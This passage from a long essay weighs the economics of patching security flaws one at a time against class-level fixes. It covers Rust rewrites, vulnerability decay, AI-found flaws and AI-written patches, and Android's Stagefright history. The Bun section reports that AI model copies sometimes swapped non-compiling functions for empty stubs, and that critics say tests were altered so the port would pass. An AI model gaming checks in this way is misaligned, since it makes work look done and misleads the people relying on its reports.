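The disclosure system also cannot have created the habit of patching bugs one at a time, because specialists were complaining about "penetrate and patch" in the early 1970s, long before CVE numbers, monthly patch days or modern bounties existed. It did make single fixes quicker, cheaper and easier to show to a manager. Its effect should be strongest where a class-level fix was affordable and only attention was lacking, as with SQL injection. Better incentives in the CVE system would have done much less for curl, whose maintainers look after hundreds of thousands of lines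 of C that they began writing almost thirty years ago.

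## The view that old code made patching the reasonable choice

curl's maintainers could rule out most of its memory errors by rewriting it in Rust. But they would have to replace all of its C code, reproduce the behaviour that billions of installations rely on, and keep repairing the old version until the new one was ready. Patching one flaw may mean changing ten lines. Many engineers therefore think vendors were right to patch legacy code, meaning existing code that is still in use and costly to replace. In their view the law and the market mattered less than the size of K, the cost of the class-level fix.

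### What a rewrite used to cost

Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, cites an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line, but doesn't give its source. He manages a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, that aims to translate C into Rust automatically. In the earlier example, patching costs a vendor that bears 10% of its users' losses about $107 million over ten years. At $1,000 a line, rewriting would cost that vendor less than patching only if its product had fewer than about 107,000 lines. If the vendor bore all the losses, the limit would be about 910,000 lines. Both limits are far below the Linux kernel's more than 40 million lines.

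The real price of a rewrite may be far lower. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, had 535,496 lines of code. Its founder, Jarred Sumner, estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that three engineers who knew the code well could have rewritten it by hand in about a year. At $300,000 per engineer, that comes to less than $2 a line. Neither figure is a measurement, and rewrites tend to overrun. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes a typical case in which a team expects to need nine months, but other programmers keep adding features to the old version, so after nine months six months of work remain. If the remaining work keeps shrinking by a third each round, those six months are followed by four more, and the total approaches 27 months.

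### The missing language

Rust, the first practical replacement for C in low-level software, also arrived late, although memory-safe languages in general are older than C. Lisp, from around 1960, has a garbage collector, which finds memory the running program no longer uses and reclaims it. Programmers don't free memory themselves, so they can't keep using it by mistake after freeing it. Java made the technique mainstream. But a garbage collector needs extra memory and runs at times the programmer doesn't fully control, which makes it a poor fit for an operating system or the software that controls a car's brakes. Researchers built experimental operating systems in garbage-collected languages, including SPIN in the 1990s and Microsoft's Singularity in the 2000s, but no vendor turned one into a mainstream product.

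Some languages came close to memory safety without a garbage collector. Ada, a language from the early 1980s commissioned by the US Defense Department, checks that a program stays inside its arrays, but programmers can still release memory too early. Cyclone, a safer dialect of C from the early 2000s, kept track of how long each piece of memory stayed valid, but it remained a research project. Rust took up that idea. Each piece of memory has one owner, and the compiler rejects code that could use the memory after its owner has released it. Graydon Hoare began Rust as a personal project in 2006, Mozilla later sponsored it, and version 1.0 came out in May 2015.

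This is a good defence of people who wrote kernels and browsers in C and C++, but a weaker one of people who wrote mail programs and office software in them, since many of those programs could have run acceptably in Java by the early 2000s. It doesn't excuse SQL injection, which programmers could have prevented without a new language.

### What tied vendors to the old version

A C library offers other programs a fixed set of function names and data layouts. Those programs pass it raw memory addresses, which safe Rust code cannot use to read or write memory. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* notes that a safe translation therefore usually has an incompatible interface. A vendor can add a wrapper that restores the old interface, but the wrapper often needs Rust's `unsafe` keyword, which permits operations the compiler cannot check. The rewritten library then still has an unchecked layer where it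 receives data from other programs.

Sometimes a vendor no longer has the source code, the text that programmers write and compile. In November 2017 Microsoft repaired a stack overflow in Equation Editor, an Office component compiled in 2000. Outside researchers compared the versions before and after the repair and concluded that Microsoft had edited the program's machine code by hand, which suggested that the company had no usable source code left. Microsoft removed the component from Office two months later.

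### Two rewrites by hand

Netscape is the usual example of the danger of rewriting old code. It released version 4 of its browser in June 1997, and in 1998 it decided to throw away the code that displayed pages and start again. The next major release, version 6, came out in November 2000 and was slow and full of faults. In the meantime, Internet Explorer took most of the market. The rewrite was not Netscape's only problem, since Microsoft was also giving Internet Explorer away with Windows. The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in 2000 that old code looks ugly partly because it contains years of bug fixes, and that a company that discards the code has to learn about those bugs again. Netscape's new code was also in C++, so the company took the risk of a rewrite without gaining memory safety.

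Mozilla, which inherited Netscape's code, later replaced a single component of its Firefox browser, the style engine, which determines the fonts, colours and sizes for each part of a page. Its engineers had twice tried and failed to make the C++ version share its work among several processor cores. In November 2017 they shipped a Rust version that could. Mozilla later counted 69 security bugs in the component's history and judged that Rust would have prevented 51 of them, or 74%. Mozilla did this count itself and had sponsored Rust. The style engine was a good candidate for replacement because it had clear boundaries and a public standard to test against. The rest of Firefox remained mostly C++.

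curl had less luck with a partial replacement. In 2020 the project began adding an optional HTTP component in Rust, and it dropped the work about four years later because hardly any users or developers had taken an interest.

### Why leaving old code alone may be enough

The best reply to the cost argument is that vendors don't have to rewrite their old code. Google argues that old code becomes safer as people find and fix its flaws, so a vendor can leave it alone and use a memory-safe language only for new code.

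Suppose programmers stop changing a piece of code, and each remaining flaw has the same chance of being found in any month. If flaws last 2.5 years (30 months) on average, about one in thirty of the remaining flaws is found each month, and (29/30)⁶⁰, or about 13%, are left after five years. In continuous time, the share left after t years is e^(−t/L), where L is the average lifetime in years, so e^(−2), or 13.5%, are left after five years. If all code starts with the same density of flaws, new code has e², or about 7.4, times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code.

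This rests partly on *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, in which Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) linked 5,914 CVE entries in 11 open-source C and C++ projects to the changes that fixed them. They estimated when each flaw was introduced by checking when programmers had last changed the lines around the fix. An estimate for a single flaw can be wrong by years, but for 1,171 flaws with a known origin, the average estimated lifetime was only 117 days too long. Lifetimes closely followed the exponential curve, except for the oldest few per cent.

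The flaws lasted 4.1 years on average, though, and with that average five-year-old code has only 3.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code. The average was 2.1 years in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and 7.1 years in the encryption library OpenSSL. In OpenSSL, five-year-old code would still have half as many flaws per line as new code.

Google simulated a codebase that doubles every six years and moves its new code to memory-safe languages over ten years, with flaws lasting 2.5 years on average. The number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell even though the amount of unsafe code had grown. Google's transition follows an S-shaped curve, but the simplified version below assumes an even shift over the ten years and starts with 10 million lines, all unsafe.

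| Year | All code | Memory-unsafe code | Undiscovered memory flaws, 2.5-year lifetime | Undiscovered memory flaws, 4.1-year lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million lines | 10 million lines | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 17.8 million | 15.7 million | 121 | 130 |
| 10 | 31.7 million | 18.8 million | 61 | 86 |
| 15 | 56.6 million | 18.8 million | 8 | 25 |

The last two columns set the starting number at 100. Nobody in this example rewrites any old code, yet most of the flaws are gone by year 15. Flaws become more common at first, so a manager who checked after five years might cancel the programme. Android has since reported a large fall of this kind. The vendor also needs tools that let old and new code work together, and Google gave the Rust Foundation $1 million in 2024 to improve them.

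### Where the decay argument fails

The 7.4 figure is probably too high even for Google's own products. Most of the code in a fast-growing product is young, so most of the flaws found there would be young even if old code never improved. If flaws are 2.5 years old on average when repaired, and the code doubles every six years, growth explains part of that low average, and the true difference between new and five-year-old code would be about 4 times. Alexopoulos and colleagues did find that vulnerable code was younger on average than code in general, which suggests that ageing has some effect apart from growth.

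A study of repaired flaws also cannot include the ones nobody has found. Alexopoulos and colleagues consider the objection that old code seems safe only because nobody looks at it. They doubt that people search very old code much differently from old code, but they don't test this.

The argument also holds only if the old code stays unchanged. If programmers change 200,000 lines of C a year and introduce one flaw per thousand lines, they add 200 flaws a year. If a flaw lasts 2.5 years on average, the number of hidden flaws settles at about 500 instead of falling to zero. But if nobody maintains the code, any flaws people find go unrepaired.

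AI systems that make code easier to search pose a newer problem for this view. The curve reflects decades in which reading old code took a skilled person a long time. If attackers can search 20-year-old code almost as easily as last month's, flaws that would have stayed hidden for years may all surface within a few months. Old code has few flaws per line, but there is a lot of it. The same tools help a vendor that searches before attackers do.

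### Bun in eleven days

Sumner had written Bun in Zig, a newer low-level language that, like C, makes programmers manage memory by hand. Bun's bug list was full of memory leaks and cases where the program used memory after releasing it. His team already ran fuzzers and memory checks around the clock, and planned stricter coding rules. In May 2026 he tried a full rewrite with an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

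Sumner first spent about three hours with the model working out how Zig patterns should map to Rust. The model then went through the code to decide how long each piece of data had to stay valid, which the Rust compiler checks, unlike Zig's. After a trial on three files, about 64 copies of the model worked at once on the 1,448 source files. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The first complete version had about 16,000 compiler errors. The copies sometimes replaced a function that would not compile with an empty one, until Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds.

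The Rust version passed the whole test suite on all six platforms eleven days after Sumner started, and he merged it. The work would have cost about $165,000 at the model's public price, or 31 cents a line.

The rewrite caused 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Many came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. For example, a check inside Zig's `assert` always runs, but the compiler removes Rust's `debug_assert!` from the released program, and in one place this also removed a necessary function call. The port also copied an old off-by-one error from the Zig code that nobody had noticed. On Mac and Linux, the Zig version would have written past the end of a block of memory, a possible vulnerability, but the Rust version crashed instead.

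About 4% of the new code is in `unsafe` blocks, most of them single lines that call C or C++ libraries. Bun still depends on several of those libraries, including the JavaScript engine from Apple's Safari browser, so the rewrite did not make the whole product memory-safe.

Translating the code was quicker than releasing it. Bun (2026) announced the stable version on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a frustrated user, lists the release dates the team had missed and counts more than 5,000 proposed changes awaiting a decision. Critics quoted in Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* say the team altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says the team didn't skip or delete any tests, which doesn't rule out altering them.

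### How good AI translations are

DARPA's TRACTOR programme began in June 2025 with six teams. According to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, the programme aims for the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the teams' translators, partly on programs the teams haven't seen, by checking whether the Rust gives the same output as the C. In *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) warn that the reliability of this check depends on its test cases. They also found that a translation can look safer than it is. One team's Rust contained a safe version of a function, but the program never called it, because an unsafe wrapper carried out the function's task itself.

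Researchers who build C-to-Rust translators report mixed results. *Translator vs. Challenger* (2026) describes an AI system whose Rust code passed the tests for 69 of 100 C projects. Translators that start from a rule-based conversion passed up to 98%, but their output keeps so many of C's unchecked memory operations that it is little safer than the original.

In *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, Hassnain (2026) independently checked the published output of eleven translators. The test ran each C program and its Rust translation on the same inputs and counted a difference only where the C program's behaviour was well defined. All eleven had released faulty translations. These contained 160 defects in total, 93 of which caused wrong results or crashes on ordinary inputs. For example, one Rust version of `tail`, a standard tool that prints the end of a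 file, printed the last three lines when asked for the last three bytes.

The translators' own checks accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of those cases, the check never compared the original program and its translation on an input that would have exposed the fault. One system recorded 90 passes from a tool meant to prove that the two programs match, but the tool never got as far as comparing them. Of 34 systems Hassnain surveyed, only one reported testing its own check on translations known to be wrong.

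Hassnain worked alone, with help from an AI model. Some of the translators date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. But the count of 160 is probably too low, because the tests caught between 20% and 91% of the bugs Hassnain planted, depending on the translator. Several defects were harmless-looking differences in how programs read numbers, but they would cause problems for a customer whose scripts depend on the old behaviour.

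### What still costs money

Translating a program has become cheap, at least for programs like Bun, but showing that the new version does what the old one did still costs money. Bun was unusually well placed to show this because its tests, written in TypeScript, worked on either version and made more than a million checks per run. Wallach notes that old codebases often lack good tests, and thinks it is harder to produce evidence that the two versions are equivalent than to do the translation. A vendor without tests has to write them first, often for behaviour that nobody still working there understands.

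Human review would also cost more than the translation did. Bun's Rust version has about 780,000 lines. A programmer who read 200 lines an hour would need 3,900 hours, which at $100 an hour comes to $390,000, more than twice what the AI model cost. Sumner read a lot of the code himself but relied mainly on the tests and the AI reviewers.

Makers of cars, aircraft and medical devices have to produce evidence of safety for regulators or independent assessors, and if they rewrite the software in a new language, they have to produce much of that evidence again. The compiler needs evidence of its own. Several companies sell Rust compilers qualified for use in cars, according to Wallach, but those for aircraft, trains and spacecraft are still only planned. There may also be no practical way to install a new version on a device already in service.

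Vendors can reduce these costs by choosing which code to rewrite. Wallach suggests starting with parsers, the code that reads complicated data from strangers, such as PDF files. He says parsers "arguably" account for 80% of the CVE entries for C and C++ programs, though he gives no source for the figure. A parser is also easier to test than most code, because a tester can feed millions of files to the old and new versions and compare the results.

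The fall in the price of rewriting makes it possible to test the old-code view. If cost was what kept vendors patching, those with good tests and no certification duties should now begin to rewrite. Sumner's decision to rewrite fits this, since he says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the same kinds of bug forever. But his company belongs to the maker of the AI model he used, which gave him cheap access and a reason to show what the model could do. If vendors without those advantages keep patching even though a rewrite would cost them only a few hundred thousand dollars, old code was not their main obstacle.

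## The view that patching singly was sensible and may finish the job

A vendor may also keep patching because patching is the better use of its money. A company shouldn't spend without limit on security, and attackers use only a few of the flaws that vendors repair. Because a program contains a finite number of flaws, repairing them one by one could eventually remove them all.

The spending limit is ordinary economics. If a company's first $1 million of security spending prevents $10 million of losses, its second prevents $3 million and its third prevents $500,000, it should stop after the second, even though the third would prevent some break-ins. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb calculated that, for two broad types of risk, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it expects. But this limits only how much a vendor spends, not whether the $2 million pays for patches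 or for a database library that rejects queries built by joining pieces of text.

### Few flaws are ever attacked

The CVE list gained about 48,000 entries in 2025. That year CISA added 245 flaws to its catalogue of known exploited flaws, equal to 0.5% of the new entries, and VulnCheck counted 884, equal to 1.8%. The true share of new flaws that were exploited is uncertain, because some of the exploited flaws were older and some attacks go unnoticed.

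Patching flaws one at a time can be cheaper for the vendor than a class-level fix if attacks are rare. The earlier example assumed that each flaw cost users an average of $5 million. Suppose instead that users spend $1 million installing each patch and lose another $4 million only when attackers use the flaw, which happens with one flaw in 50. The average cost to users falls to $1.08 million. A vendor that bears 10% of this pays $208,000 per flaw including the patch, or about $37 million over ten years, compared with $50 million for a class-level fix. But the vendor and its users together still lose about $211 million, mostly from installing patches for flaws that nobody attacks, so the rarity of attacks helps explain why the vendor chose patching but is a weaker argument that the choice was sensible.

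Users could reduce this work by rushing only the patches that matter. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* gives an example from the security firm Tuskira, in which a company running 1,200 copies of the web server nginx learns of a critical flaw. The company checks which copies include the vulnerable feature, use the risky settings and accept connections from the internet without a protective filter, and finds that only three need emergency action. This sorting also takes staff time, and the company has to know exactly what it runs.

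The low share may not last, because it partly reflects how hard it used to be to write an attack. Techzine reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, built a working attack on a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. The attack would let someone host a convincing fake of a bank's website.

### Anderson's arithmetic with more testing

The usual argument against trying to find every bug is Anderson's 2001 example of a product with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. If an attacker finds one bug in 1,000 hours, a defender who tests for 10 million hours has only a 1% chance of having found the same one. Anderson gives the chance as 10%, but that would take 100 million hours.

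After T hours of testing, the chance that a particular bug remains undiscovered is e^(−T/1,000,000,000). The table assumes that the defender tests first and fixes every bug found, and that the attacker then tests for 1,000 hours a year.

| Defender's testing | Share of bugs found | Bugs left | Attacker's average wait for a bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million hours | 1% | 990,000 | 1 year |
| 100 million hours | 9.5% | 905,000 | 1.1 years |
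| 1 billion hours | 63% | 368,000 | 2.7 years |
| 5 billion hours | 99.3% | 6,700 | about 150 years |

At 10 million hours a year, the defender would need 500 years to reach the last row. Automated testing could shorten that enormously, but attackers can use the same tools. In the following model, better tools help the attacker at first and the defender eventually. Suppose a tool multiplies both sides' hours by m. Without repairs, the attacker would find m bugs a year, but the defender's head start leaves only e^(−m/100) of the bugs, so the attacker finds m × e^(−m/100). If the tool makes both sides 100 times faster, the attacker finds 37 bugs a year instead of one. At 650 times faster, the attacker is back to about one a year, and at 1,000 times faster, the attacker finds one every 22 years.

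Anderson's suggested solution was a compiler that removes every stack overflow. If overflows were half of all the bugs, the defender would need about 693 million hours to find as many by testing. That is 69 years at the original rate, but only seven weeks with tools 500 times faster. Faster searching therefore removes much of the compiler's advantage, but the defender still has to repair what it finds. If 1% of the 500,000 bugs matter for security, a proportion Anderson also considered, the defender has 5,000 patches to write, which would cost $500 million at $100,000 each.

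### Whether old flaws run out

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, questioned whether looking for flaws helped users at all. Publishing a flaw reveals it to every attacker, and many users patch late. Suppose the attacks that follow publication cost users $10 million, and an attacker who found the flaw first would do another $2 million of damage in secret. Reporting the flaw then costs users $10 million, while keeping quiet costs them $12 million if an attacker finds it later and nothing if nobody does. Reporting is better only if the chance of an attacker finding the flaw exceeds 83%. If a program has a nearly endless supply of flaws, an attacker is unlikely to find the same one.

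Rescorla estimated the supply of flaws from the US government's vulnerability records up to May 2003. He chose four systems with 39 to 111 recorded flaws each: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a statistically reliable fall in the rate of discovery as it aged. When he grouped flaws by the year in which programmers had introduced them, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group clearly declined. He concluded only that the data could not rule out a constant rate. With as few as 39 flaws in a system, he could easily have missed a moderate decline.

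In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter looked for depletion in OpenBSD, where it was most likely because the developers had long put security first. They read old versions of the source code to find out when each flaw had appeared. Of the 140 flaws reported between May 1998 and November 2005, 87 were already in the code at the start of that period. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. They tried seven statistical models, and the only one that fitted the data well implied that about 68% of the old flaws had been found, leaving roughly 40 after seven and a half years of careful work.

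Nobody recorded how many hours people spent searching, so declining interest may explain part of the drop. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated from less data that depletion would start sooner and go faster.

Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added 1,630 Firefox flaws from 2011 to 2020. Both programs became safer with age, but newer code did not necessarily start out safer than older code had. Patching reduced the number of old flaws while programmers kept adding new ones.

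### Firefox's 271 flaws

Firefox then showed how many flaws can remain in a program that seems to be improving. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, version 148 fixed 22 security bugs that an earlier Anthropic model had helped find. For version 150, Mozilla used an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271. Shi and colleagues' total averages about 180 a year, so version 150 fixed about 18 months' worth. The comparison is loose because Mozilla often groups several memory errors under one CVE number.

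Mozilla concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all. In its view, attackers had the advantage because they could spend months of skilled work finding one bug that automated tools had missed. If a machine can find whatever a skilled person can, the defender can find it first. Mozilla says it has seen no type of flaw that people can find and the model can't, and that the model has found no flaw that an elite researcher couldn't have. If the model kept finding flaws beyond human understanding, that would suggest the search had no clear end. However, Mozilla is judging its own product, and it made these claims after one large search.

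The 271 flaws also make the earlier falling rates less reassuring. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can't just fix all the security bugs*, cites the security researcher Halvar Flake, who compared bug-hunting to fishing in a murky lake. Someone who stops catching fish may have emptied the lake or may be using the wrong rod.

Testers can estimate how many bugs remain by planting some. In Anderson's example from *System Evaluation and Assurance*, a 2008 chapter of his textbook, a tester finds 70 of 100 planted bugs and 70 real ones, which suggests that about 30 real ones remain. This estimate assumes that the real bugs are as easy to find as the planted ones, and Anderson expected more to remain in practice.

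### More reports than repairs

Anthropic also searches open-source projects that have far fewer staff than Mozilla. Coopersmith (2026) quoted the programme's figures for May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) has since published newer ones.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
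| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. Tuskira had put the spring rate at about one and a half patches a day, so maintainers have become faster. But at three a day, they would need nearly four years to clear the reports they already have, even if no more arrived.

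The backlog is probably smaller than it looks. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers have had little time to patch the most recently reported ones. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without that check, so some of those may be wrong. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also explains that the November totals leave out duplicates that earlier totals included, so the daily rate of reports is approximate.

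However, "patched" means only that the project has released a repair. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between the private report and the fix reaching a company's machines. According to Techzine, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high-severity and critical flaws that Anthropic had reported by late May. That is 14%, compared with 6% of all the reported flaws, so maintainers were patching serious flaws faster than the rest, but most of the serious ones still had no known patch. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic says the limit is now the number of people available to check, report and repair flaws.

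Most of the flaws are familiar types. Roughly two thirds of the CVE records that Anthropic has published from the programme describe memory errors. Three describe SQL injection flaws, including one in the publishing program Ghost that let a visitor without an account read the database. AI search has sped up the discovery of flaws that class-level fixes would have prevented.

### Patches written by AI

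If people repair flaws too slowly, AI systems could write patches too. The password-manager company 1Password tested this on six flaws in software such as Chrome and the Linux kernel (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The researchers chose flaws disclosed between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the official patches in training. ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made 6,480 attempts under varied conditions. The researchers discarded 400 in which a model appeared to look up the official patch.

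1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results:

- 26.0% of the patches closed the hole and changed nothing else that mattered.
- 20.1% closed it but changed the program's behaviour in other ways, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left it open, added a new flaw, or both.

More than a third of the patches in the first two groups were fragile. For example, a flaw in Spring AI, a library for Java programs, let a user's text reach a component that runs it as code. The models often patched it by disabling certain characters in the text, as the programmer did by doubling quotation marks in the login form. A sound patch would have replaced the component with a restricted one.

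These figures are probably too pessimistic about ordinary flaws. 1Password deliberately chose repairs that affected several files or functions, and it gave the models wrong information in some of the tests. With carefully checked information, the share of clean patches rose to 31%. The company has also acknowledged criticism that its settings may have held the models back. Human programmers do better, although the figures for them cover released patches and 1Password measured first drafts. About 7% of human security fixes in open-source projects fail to close the hole completely, and nearly 5% harm the software in some other way.

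The grading is also questionable, since the same two models did most of it, each checking its own patches and the other's. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) claims that, by the paper's own account, the grading system missed most of the defects it was supposed to catch. If so, the true share of clean patches is probably below 26%.

AI could make single repairs cheaper even if many of its patches are poor. Each attempt cost between $2 and $3, so a clean patch cost about $10, but someone still has to identify it. If an engineer spends two hours at $100 an hour judging each of roughly four attempts, the total is nearly $800. This excludes most of the testing and release work in the earlier $100,000, but it suggests that AI could lower p, the vendor's cost per patch, and make patching flaws one at a time more attractive. Anthropic advised 1Password to check patches by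 running them instead of only reading them, and to have experts make the final decision.

### When patching catches up

Finding flaws faster doesn't remove them unless repairs keep up. Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden flaws, and AI tools can find them as quickly as the team can repair them. Suppose also that programmers add 100 new flaws a year, or 30 if a fix for a whole class of flaws prevents 70% of the new ones.

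| Repairs a year | Time to clear the flaws, 100 new ones a year | Time to clear the flaws, 30 new ones a year |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Never; the number grows by 20 a year | 20 years |
| 150 | 20 years | about 8 years |
| 600 | 2 years | about 1 year 9 months |

Patching bugs one at a time will eventually finish the job if a team repairs flaws faster than programmers add them, though each bad patch that adds a flaw slows progress. A team that can make 600 repairs a year would finish only three months sooner with a fix for the whole class of bugs, while a team that can make 80 would never finish without one.

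Mozilla seems closer to the 600 row. It repaired 271 flaws for one release, and it advises other teams that they may have to put everything else aside. Many of the volunteer projects in Anthropic's programme are probably closer to the 80 row. Mozilla also sees a risk that, if AI systems write more of its code, the program could outgrow what people can understand and bugs could multiply faster than the tools find them.

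Some flaws would remain even with ample staff. Saxe gives the example of a hospital that allows only doctors with US citizenship to see certain records, but whose software also lets in nurse practitioners. An AI system reading the code cannot detect this flaw if the rule isn't written in the program, and a library that prevents SQL injection would not catch it either. Saxe considers memory errors the easy case, because a tool can recognise them without knowing what the software is for.

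By 2020, Anderson no longer expected patching to finish the job. In *Assurance and Sustainability* (2020), a chapter in a later edition of his textbook, he described phones and laptops as "sort-of secure" because vendors patched them once a month. Makers of cars and medical devices had tested heavily before sale and then hoped no patch would be needed, since patching meant a physical recall. He thought buyers should now ask how long and how diligently a vendor will keep patching. By that standard, monthly patching is worthwhile even if the flaws never run out.

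## Android from the Stagefright patches to memory-safe code

Google began releasing monthly security patches for Android in August 2015, nine days after the security firm Zimperium disclosed a set of flaws in an Android component called Stagefright. It patched and hardened Android for about four years before it began changing the languages it used for new code. Google published figures throughout, so Android is a useful test of the competing explanations.

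### A video message that could take over a phone

Stagefright is the C++ library that plays audio and video on Android. Zimperium's Joshua Drake found that an attacker who knew a phone's number could send it a multimedia message that ran the attacker's code, in some cases without the owner opening it. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Android Stagefright contains multiple vulnerabilities* (2015), web pages, emails and memory cards could also carry the attack. Virus Bulletin reported the scale in *Stagefright vulnerability leaves 950 million Android devices vulnerable to remote code execution* (2015).

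Most of the flaws began with an integer overflow. A program stores each number in a fixed number of digits, and a sum that needs more loses its leading digits. Suppose a program can store only three digits per number. It has read 600 bytes of a video and, according to the file, another 500 follow. The total is 1,100, which the program stores as 100. It sets aside 100 bytes, copies in the 600 it already has, and overwrites whatever comes next in memory.

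Stagefright ran inside a process called mediaserver, which handled most media tasks and so had access to the camera, microphone, Bluetooth and internet. An attacker who took over the library gained the same access and, on some older phones, system privileges.

### Why the fixes arrived slowly

Google had told phone makers about the flaws by 25 June, a month before Zimperium published (Google, 2015). But Google could send updates directly only to its own Nexus phones. Other makers had to adapt each update to their own models, and carriers often tested it before passing it on. In the United States, carriers largely controlled the update process, according to the CERT Coordination Center.

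Thomas, Beresford and Rice (2015), in *Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem*, measured update delays on 20,400 devices whose owners had installed a research app. Between July 2011 and July 2015, Google released 28 versions of Android that reached a significant number of these devices, and device makers and carriers turned them into 1,270 versions. The average device received 1.26 updates a year, or one every 290 days. Even if every update had contained every available fix, a new fix would have taken about 145 days on average to reach a device.

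Thomas and colleagues also checked the devices for 11 critical flaws. Excluding devices whose status was unclear, an average of 87.7% were exposed to at least one. The owners were volunteers, and exposed phones had not necessarily been attacked. The researchers concluded that manufacturers were the main bottleneck, not Google, the carriers or the users.

"Security Metrics for the Android Ecosystem" compared the phone market with Akerlof's market for used cars, because a maker knew whether it would keep updating a phone and the buyer did not. To help buyers, the paper scored makers out of 10. Android as a whole scored 2.87, Google's Nexus phones 5.17, and LG, the best of the other makers, 3.97. These scores are better evidence for the lemons argument than the complaints Anderson relied on, though they concern the supply of patches and not how many flaws a phone had to begin with.

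The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, suggested in 2018 that some companies never issued updates because doing so can be slow and expensive. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that the agency blamed the delay and expense largely on makers customising the operating system for each device. According to WSGR Data Advisor, another legal blog, makers that controlled their own operating system tended to promise longer support because it cost them less. Small makers also had fewer customers to spread the cost over.

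Zimperium (2016) estimated that up to 850 million devices were still vulnerable in March 2016. The firm sells phone security, so it stood to gain from a high estimate, but the Cambridge figures make a large number plausible.

### Monthly patches and a harder target

One of the original patches was itself faulty. It subtracted the size of the new data from the largest total the program could store, then rejected the file if the data already read was larger than the remainder. In the three-digit example, 999 − 500 leaves 499, which is less than 600, so the program rejects the file. But the program stored the size of the new data in a field twice as long, so an attacker could claim 1,500 new bytes. The program can't represent the negative result of 999 − 1,500, so it wraps round to 999,499. The 600 bytes already read then appear to fit, and the program stores the total of 2,100 as 100, just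 as before.

Google gave this mistake its own CVE number and fixed it too. Android Authority (2015) reported that Google had promised monthly updates for Nexus phones and would also add the fixes to Android's public source code. The first bulletin listed each flaw separately with a severity rating and credited the people who had found them. One of these people was the first to earn a reward from Android's new bounty programme.

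The bulletins soon became long. Farhang, Kirdan and colleagues (2019), in *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?*, collected 2,470 patched flaws from 42 monthly bulletins up to January 2019, or about 59 a month. More than half concerned components from the chip maker Qualcomm or the Linux kernel, which Android uses. On average, these fixes appeared in a bulletin 308 days after Qualcomm made them and 325 days after the Linux developers did.

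Critical flaws in mediaserver kept appearing almost every month, according to SecurityWeek, so Google changed the component itself. Austin and Vander Stoep (2016), of the Android security team, describe two measures in Android 7.0:

- The compiler added a check to arithmetic throughout the media code. If a sum wrapped round, the program stopped before it could overwrite anything. Android's media team first had to find and fix most of the harmless overflows, which would otherwise have crashed the player.
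- Google split mediaserver into several processes with fewer permissions each. The part containing Stagefright could no longer reach the camera, microphone, photos or internet, so an attacker who took it over would need another flaw to do much damage.

The overflow check goes further than a stack canary because it catches the original arithmetic mistake and makes new ones show up as crashes during testing. Austin and Vander Stoep say it would have stopped most of the reported Stagefright flaws. But programmers can still make the mistake, and the check does not protect against memory errors with other causes, such as using memory after releasing it.

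### A new language for new code

Google says the Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019, because memory errors were becoming more expensive and complicated to manage. Most of Android's upper layers were already written in Java, and app developers also used Kotlin, a newer memory-safe language, but neither suits the lower layers. In April 2021, after 18 months of preparation, Google announced in *Rust in the Android platform* (2021) that its programmers could use Rust there.

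In that announcement, Google also explained why it no longer thought hardening and testing were enough. A fuzzer finds a memory error only if a test triggers it. Google's tools were finding bugs faster than people could fix them, and only a handful of people could write and review fixes for some complicated C++ code. Sandboxes, which confine a process to a few permissions, use extra memory and time. Google required C and C++ code that handled untrusted data to run in a tight sandbox, so each new feature of this kind added to that overhead, whereas Rust code could do the same work without a sandbox.

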